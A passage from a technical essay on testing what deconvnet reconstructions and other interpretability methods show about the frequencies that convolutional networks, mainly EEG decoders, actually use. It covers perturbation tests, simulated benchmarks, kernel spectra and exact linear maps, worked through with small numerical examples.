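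In a second-layer picture, the filter's weights still determine which pieces appear, although the switches can change their positions. Suppose one filter has a positive weight for vertical edges and a negative weight for horizontal ones, and another has the opposite weights. With identical switches, the deconvnet draws the first filter using only vertical edges and the second using only horizontal ones.

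Springenberg and colleagues obtained patterns for the first three layers of a trained network without using an input image, so those patterns can only have come from the weights.

A picture that depends on the chosen filter can still be inaccurate, because silent filters can add false patterns in the backward pass. But the objection that the deconvnet mostly redraws its input is much weaker for early layers than for late ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi's published comparison covers only the last pooling layer and class outputs of AlexNet, so it does not show the depth at which the input begins to dominate. Repeating the comparison at each layer, with the switches fixed and only the filter changed, would locate that depth for a given network.

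## Testing which frequencies and features a network uses

A network uses a frequency band if changing only that band in the input changes the network's output. Likewise, a filter uses a band if changing only that band changes the filter's response. A filter may use a band that the network does not, if later layers discard the filter's response. A deconvnet reconstruction cannot show whether the filter or the network uses a band, because the deconvnet projects one response backwards and never changes the input.

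A deconvnet's picture can contain a frequency that the unit does not use, as the earlier two-filter example shows. On the input (1, 5), filter A, (1, 1)/2, gives 3 and filter B, (1, −1)/2, is inactive. The deconvnet's picture of the unit that adds their responses is (3, 0), which has as much power in the fastest wave as in the constant. Adding the fastest wave with amplitude 1 turns the input into (2, 4). A still gives 3 and B stays inactive, so the unit's response does not change.

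That conclusion holds only for small changes. A fast wave of amplitude 3 changes the input to (4, 2), which activates B and raises the response to 4. A claim about which frequencies a network uses therefore needs to include the size of the change and the set of inputs.

A unit can also use a frequency band that is missing from the picture. Suppose the unit has a weight of 1 for A and −0.5 for B. On the input (5, 1), A outputs 3 and B outputs 2, so the unit outputs 2. The deconvnet sends 2 back to A and −1 to B, and the rectifier removes the −1. The resulting picture is (1, 1), which contains no fast wave. But the unit does use the fast wave, because strengthening it to make the input (6, 0) lowers the response to 1.5.

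### Perturbing amplitudes at random

The best-known test of this kind for EEG comes from Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*. Their networks read raw recordings and decided whether a person was moving the left hand, the right hand or the feet, or resting. The test has five steps:

1. Convert each training trial into its frequencies with a Fourier transform.
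2. Add random noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, to the amplitudes and leave the phases alone.
3. Convert the result back into a recording.
4. Run the network on the original and the altered trial, and record how much each class output changes.
5. Repeat with 400 random perturbations, and correlate the noise added at each frequency and electrode with the change in each output.

Because the noise at each frequency is independent, one set of runs tests all the frequencies together. The correlations are small even for amplitudes that matter. If an output depends equally on 100 amplitudes, each has a correlation of only 0.1 with the output. The correlations are therefore useful for comparing amplitudes but of little use for judging the absolute strength of an effect.

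The deep network's correlations, averaged over electrodes and classes, peaked in the alpha, beta and gamma bands (7–13, 13–31 and 71–91 hertz). An older decoding method that works on one band at a time was most accurate at similar frequencies. Raising the amplitude between 20 and 30 hertz shifted the network's predictions towards "rest" and away from the three movements, which fits the known drop in beta power when people move.

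Schirrmeister and colleagues warn against reading their maps as facts about the brain. Raising alpha on the right side of the scalp increased the network's output for the right hand, but alpha there does not necessarily rise during right-hand movements. The network may be using those electrodes to cancel noise that both sides share. Haufe and colleagues described how this kind of cancellation can give large weights to electrodes that don't carry the signal.

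The result also depends on how the noise is scaled. If a recording's amplitude at 40 hertz is an eighth of its amplitude at 5 hertz, noise that changes the 5 hertz amplitude by 5% will change the 40 hertz amplitude by 40% when the same amount is added to both. Equal noise measures how sensitive the network is to each frequency, while noise scaled to each frequency's usual variation better estimates how much that frequency affects the output in practice. A linear correlation also misses a network that responds the same way to increases and decreases, and a test that doesn't change the phases cannot detect reliance on timing.

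A second method in the same study correlates the power of each band within a filter's receptive field with the filter's output, then subtracts the same correlation for an untrained network. The correlations grew in the deeper layers. This method doesn't alter the input, so a filter may correlate with alpha only because alpha rises and falls with something else the filter responds to. Applying the five steps above to the filter's response, instead of the class outputs, would remove that doubt.

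### Removing a whole band

A simpler test filters one band out of the recordings and measures how far accuracy falls. The drop is easy to understand, but the filtered recordings may be unlike anything in the training data. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* describes this as a general weakness of methods that alter the data. Accuracy could fall because a resting recording with no alpha rhythm at all is unusual, or because a sharp filter leaves ripples around sudden jumps such as eye blinks.

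Accuracy can also stay the same after removing a band that the network does use. Suppose an output equals the larger of two scores, one from alpha and one from beta, and both are 5. Removing either band alone leaves the output at 5, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who removed only one band at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

Replacing a frequency band with the same band from another person's recording keeps its power realistic, but the combination may still be unusual. Retraining the network on filtered data avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests whether the remaining bands hold enough information for the task rather than which bands the original network uses. The same limit applies to the networks that Frija-Altarac and Toews retrained with smoothed kernels.

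Small random perturbations are less prone to these problems. Schirrmeister and colleagues checked that accuracy on the altered trials stayed above 99.5% of its original level. This check is reassuring but not strict, because it used the training trials, which a classifier often classifies with enough confidence to stay correct even when the input is altered in unusual ways.

### Benchmarks with a known signal

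Researchers can also test explanations on simulated recordings, because they know what went into the recordings. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) compared twelve methods this way, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. They placed artificial sources in a model of the head, computed the voltages at 62 electrodes, and added noise at five levels. Each recording lasted one second at 250 samples per second.

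They trained separate networks on three tasks. In the temporal task, four classes differed in the timing, sign or source of a brief deflection. In the spectral task, each class had a burst in a different band: 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 hertz. In the spatial task, two classes differed in the location of the source. All the networks had six convolutional layers, five over time and one across electrodes, with ReLUs and max or average pooling between the earlier layers.

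For the first two tasks, Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal scored the heat maps by relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the region with the planted signal. For the spatial task, they used the cosine similarity between the map and the true pattern over the scalp. They then randomised the weights or the training labels and measured how much the maps still resembled the originals.

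| Task | Accuracy of the deconvnet's maps | Maps after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | In the middle of the twelve | Much like the originals |
| Spectral | In a large group close behind the best | Much like the originals |
| Spatial | Among the worst three | Neither the most nor the least similar |

DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, ranked first on the temporal and spectral tasks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, and the gradient multiplied by the input were close behind. Randomisation substantially changed the maps of all three.

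The deconvnet did well on the spectral task, but we can't infer much from this about the frequencies in its reconstructions. A heat map has one value per electrode and time point, so a good score means that the map marked the time of the burst. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal suggest using activation maximisation or perturbation to find the relevant band. The bursts also lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds, about half of the recording. If every electrode counts as part of the planted region, a map with the same value everywhere would score about 0.5, which may be why most methods did well.

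The poor spatial score is also ambiguous. A network can locate a source from a few electrodes even though the source's voltage spreads over all of them, so a map that marks only the electrodes the network relies on would match the true pattern badly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradient maps use the same weights and scored well on the spatial task.

The spectral network's accuracy fell from 98.0% on recordings with the least noise to 42.0% on those with the most, where guessing would give 25%. If a network has barely learned the planted signal, a map that misses the signal may accurately reflect what the network uses.

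Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, used real recordings instead, so they had no planted signal to compare with. They tested seven methods, again including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, on two networks and three datasets: imagined movements, reactions to errors, and drowsiness while driving. In one test, they set randomly chosen points of a recording to zero and checked whether the sum of the map values at those points predicted the change in the output. They repeated this with different numbers of points, from a single point to about 80% of the recording.

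This test intervenes on the input, but it puts the deconvnet at a disadvantage. Setting a value of 10 to zero changes the input ten times as much as setting a value of 1 to zero. The gradient multiplied by the input accounts for this difference, but the deconvnet's map does not. Zeroing isolated points also adds spikes, which contain power at all frequencies. Cui and colleagues found that even a method with good overall results could give poor maps for individual recordings, so an attractive example is weak evidence for the method that produced it.

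*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large networks pre-trained on many EEG recordings, cites the simulated benchmark as a reason for choosing LRP. For two of these networks, NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni, a version of LRP made for transformers gave no interpretable maps, so the study used the gradient multiplied by the input. It justified the switch by showing that the two methods' scalp maps agreed on four other networks. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a planted signal, since both methods could make the same mistake. The 2023 ranking also came from small convolutional networks with ReLUs, so it may not apply to these larger networks.

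### Reading the kernels directly

The Fourier transform of a first-layer temporal filter gives the filter's gain at every frequency. This method is more direct than any backward pass and uses no input, switches or rectifier. *Deep Learning-Based Decoding and Feature Visualization of Motor Imagery Speeds* (Todoroki, Phunruangsakao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a network that classified how fast 13 people imagined clenching a hand. Averaged over the filters, the gain was lowest in the theta band, rose in the alpha band, peaked in the beta band and then gradually fell.

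Todoroki and colleagues concluded that training had tuned the filters to alpha and beta rhythms. But when people imagined the medium and fast movements, about 2.1 and 2.6 times per second, the average power spectra of their recordings had their highest peaks at twice those rates, 4.2 and 5.2 hertz. Both peaks lie in the theta band, where the filters have their lowest gain. The network may not have used these peaks, or they may have been strong enough for it to use despite the low gain. The kernel spectrum is the same in both cases, but perturbing the amplitudes near 4.2 and 5.2 hertz would show which is true.

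The network was right 62% of the time on average, against a chance level of 29%, and its accuracy ranged from 48% to 80% across participants. An average filter from such a network may describe some participants much better than others.

Spatial filters, which combine signals from the electrodes, need an extra step because their weights also cancel noise. Todoroki and colleagues inverted sets of filters to get mixing matrices, which estimate how each source spreads over the electrodes. In the earlier toy example by Kindermans and colleagues, the filter (1, −1) recovers a signal that is present only in the first value. If a second filter, (0, 1), measures the distractor, the two filters form a matrix whose inverse has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the patterns of the signal and the distractor.

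But the inverse depends on the whole set of filters. If the second filter is (1, 0), the first filter's pattern becomes (0, −1), even though that filter and the signal are the same as before. Inversion gives the right pattern only when the other filters account for the rest of the recording.

Reading filters directly works best when they are long. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* describes networks with long first-layer filters as the most promising route to good explanations, but notes that these networks are often shallower and perform slightly worse. Truong and colleagues' first-layer filters, at 3 samples, are far too short to read directly.

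### The exact linear map for one input

In deeper layers, the kernels alone are not enough, because the ReLUs and pooling layers depend on the input. But for one given input, all those decisions are known. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, freeze them. A ReLU becomes a fixed mask of ones and zeros, and a pooling layer becomes a fixed selection of positions. What remains is linear:

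y = F(x₀) x + r(x₀)

Here x₀ is the input that set the masks, F is a matrix and r is the part of the output that comes from the biases. When x equals x₀, the formula gives the network's exact output. To find r, the software keeps the masks from x₀ and feeds in zeros. It computes each row of F, one per output, with an ordinary gradient calculation. A deconvnet does not use the masks, so its picture is not a row of F.

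A row of F shows exactly how much each frequency contributes to a unit's response, because the input is a sum of waves and F acts on each one separately. For the unit with weights 1 and −0.5, the row on the input (5, 1) is (0.25, 0.75). This input is the sum of a constant (3, 3) and a fast wave (2, −2). The constant contributes 3 and the fast wave −1, which add up to the response of 2. The deconvnet's picture, (1, 1), did not show the negative contribution.

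The row exactly describes the effect of small changes to the input, as long as they don't switch a ReLU or change which value max-pooling selects. Removing a frequency band may cause many such switches, so the row may not predict its effect.

The bias term can dominate. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured its average share of the class scores for 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Share of the score from r |
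|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% |
| Inception v3 | 91.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% |

They report that the share rises in better classifiers, although ResNet-152 is more accurate than VGG-19 and has a lower share. In VGG-19, most of the share came from the first two layers and the last three convolutional layers. In networks that enlarge photographs, the bias term was small.

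A classifier with a large r can still depend on the photograph, because the photograph determines which biases contribute to the output. For example, if a unit has the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a bias of 4, the patch (2, 3, 3) gives a weighted sum of 1 and a response of 5, so 80% of the response comes from the bias. The patch (5, 0, 0) gives a weighted sum of −5, so the unit outputs zero and the bias contributes nothing. A frequency can therefore affect the output by switching units on and off, which an analysis based only on F times the input does not capture.

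The exact percentages also depend on which input value is set as zero. If the software subtracts the average colour from every photograph and adjusts the first-layer biases to compensate, the outputs stay the same but the split between F and r changes. For EEG recordings, which usually have an average near zero, the split is less arbitrary.

Sending a pattern forward through F and back through its transpose extends the round-trip gain to a whole layer of a network with ReLUs. For a single linear filter, the patterns that return changed only in size are waves. In a network that enlarges photographs, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found patches of oscillation confined to parts of the image. The gain in a deep network can therefore differ from place to place, so one gain per frequency only summarises what the network does.

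### Checking a reconstruction's spectrum

These methods suggest a procedure for making claims about frequencies from a deconvnet reconstruction, starting with its raw values before any contrast adjustment.

**Dividing by the input's spectrum.** Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this step in *ResVision*, though they use a linear decoder rather than deconvolution. They measured how much fine detail survives in the image encoder of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that answers questions about pictures. They fitted the decoder on 2,560 small image patches to rebuild each patch from the encoder's output, and tested it on 512 others. For each frequency band, they divided the energy of the reconstructions by the energy of the inputs and took the square root to get an amplitude ratio, T. Alongside T they reported R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a blank one.

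| Cycles per patch | T | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.137 |
| 8 | 0.447 | below 0 |

At 8 cycles, the reconstructions have 45% of the original amplitude but still match the input less well than a blank patch would. Waves of the right frequency in the wrong places could produce this result. If the waves were unrelated to the input, R² would be −T², where T is the amplitude ratio, or about −0.2. An amplitude ratio alone therefore cannot show that the detail in a reconstruction came from the input.

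A deconvnet's overall scale is arbitrary, so only the shape of T across frequencies is meaningful, and the correlation between input and reconstruction in each band should replace R². The ratio is a gain only when the projection starts from a whole map or layer. If it starts from a single first-layer activation, dividing by an input spectrum that falls with frequency would make even a flat filter appear to favour high frequencies. Bands with almost no input power, such as those above 25 hertz in Truong and colleagues' recordings, should be left out because dividing by so little power makes the ratio meaninglessly large.

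Repeating the test on the same architecture with several sets of random weights shows the spectrum that filter length, stride and pooling produce without training. Whether the picture still looks like the input is a separate question.

If a slope in a whole-map reconstruction disappears when white noise replaces the recording, it probably came from the recording. If the slope remains with white noise but is absent with random weights, it likely came from the trained weights. The noise should have the same total power as a real recording, and the comparison only works if the filter fires on the noise.

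A report of an average spectrum should state how many filters and inputs it covers, how many filters were silent, and how the average handles the silent ones. It should also include a plot of the individual curves.

The last step is to confirm the findings by changing the amplitude of one frequency band at a time, both up and down, in real inputs that the network did not train on, and recording the filter's response. Recording the sum before the ReLU also shows how close a silent filter came to firing, but a change in that sum counts as use of the band only if the ReLU's output changes too. Repeating the measurement at the class outputs shows whether the change affects the classification.

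This step would take little computation for the flat conv6 spectra in the EEG study. Testing 25 one-hertz bands, in both directions, on 100 recordings takes 5,000 forward passes beyond the unaltered runs. If the active filters respond to changes at 4 to 8 hertz and hardly at all to equal relative changes in other bands, the flat spectra came from the deconvolution method. If they respond about equally to every band, Truong and colleagues read the reconstructions correctly.
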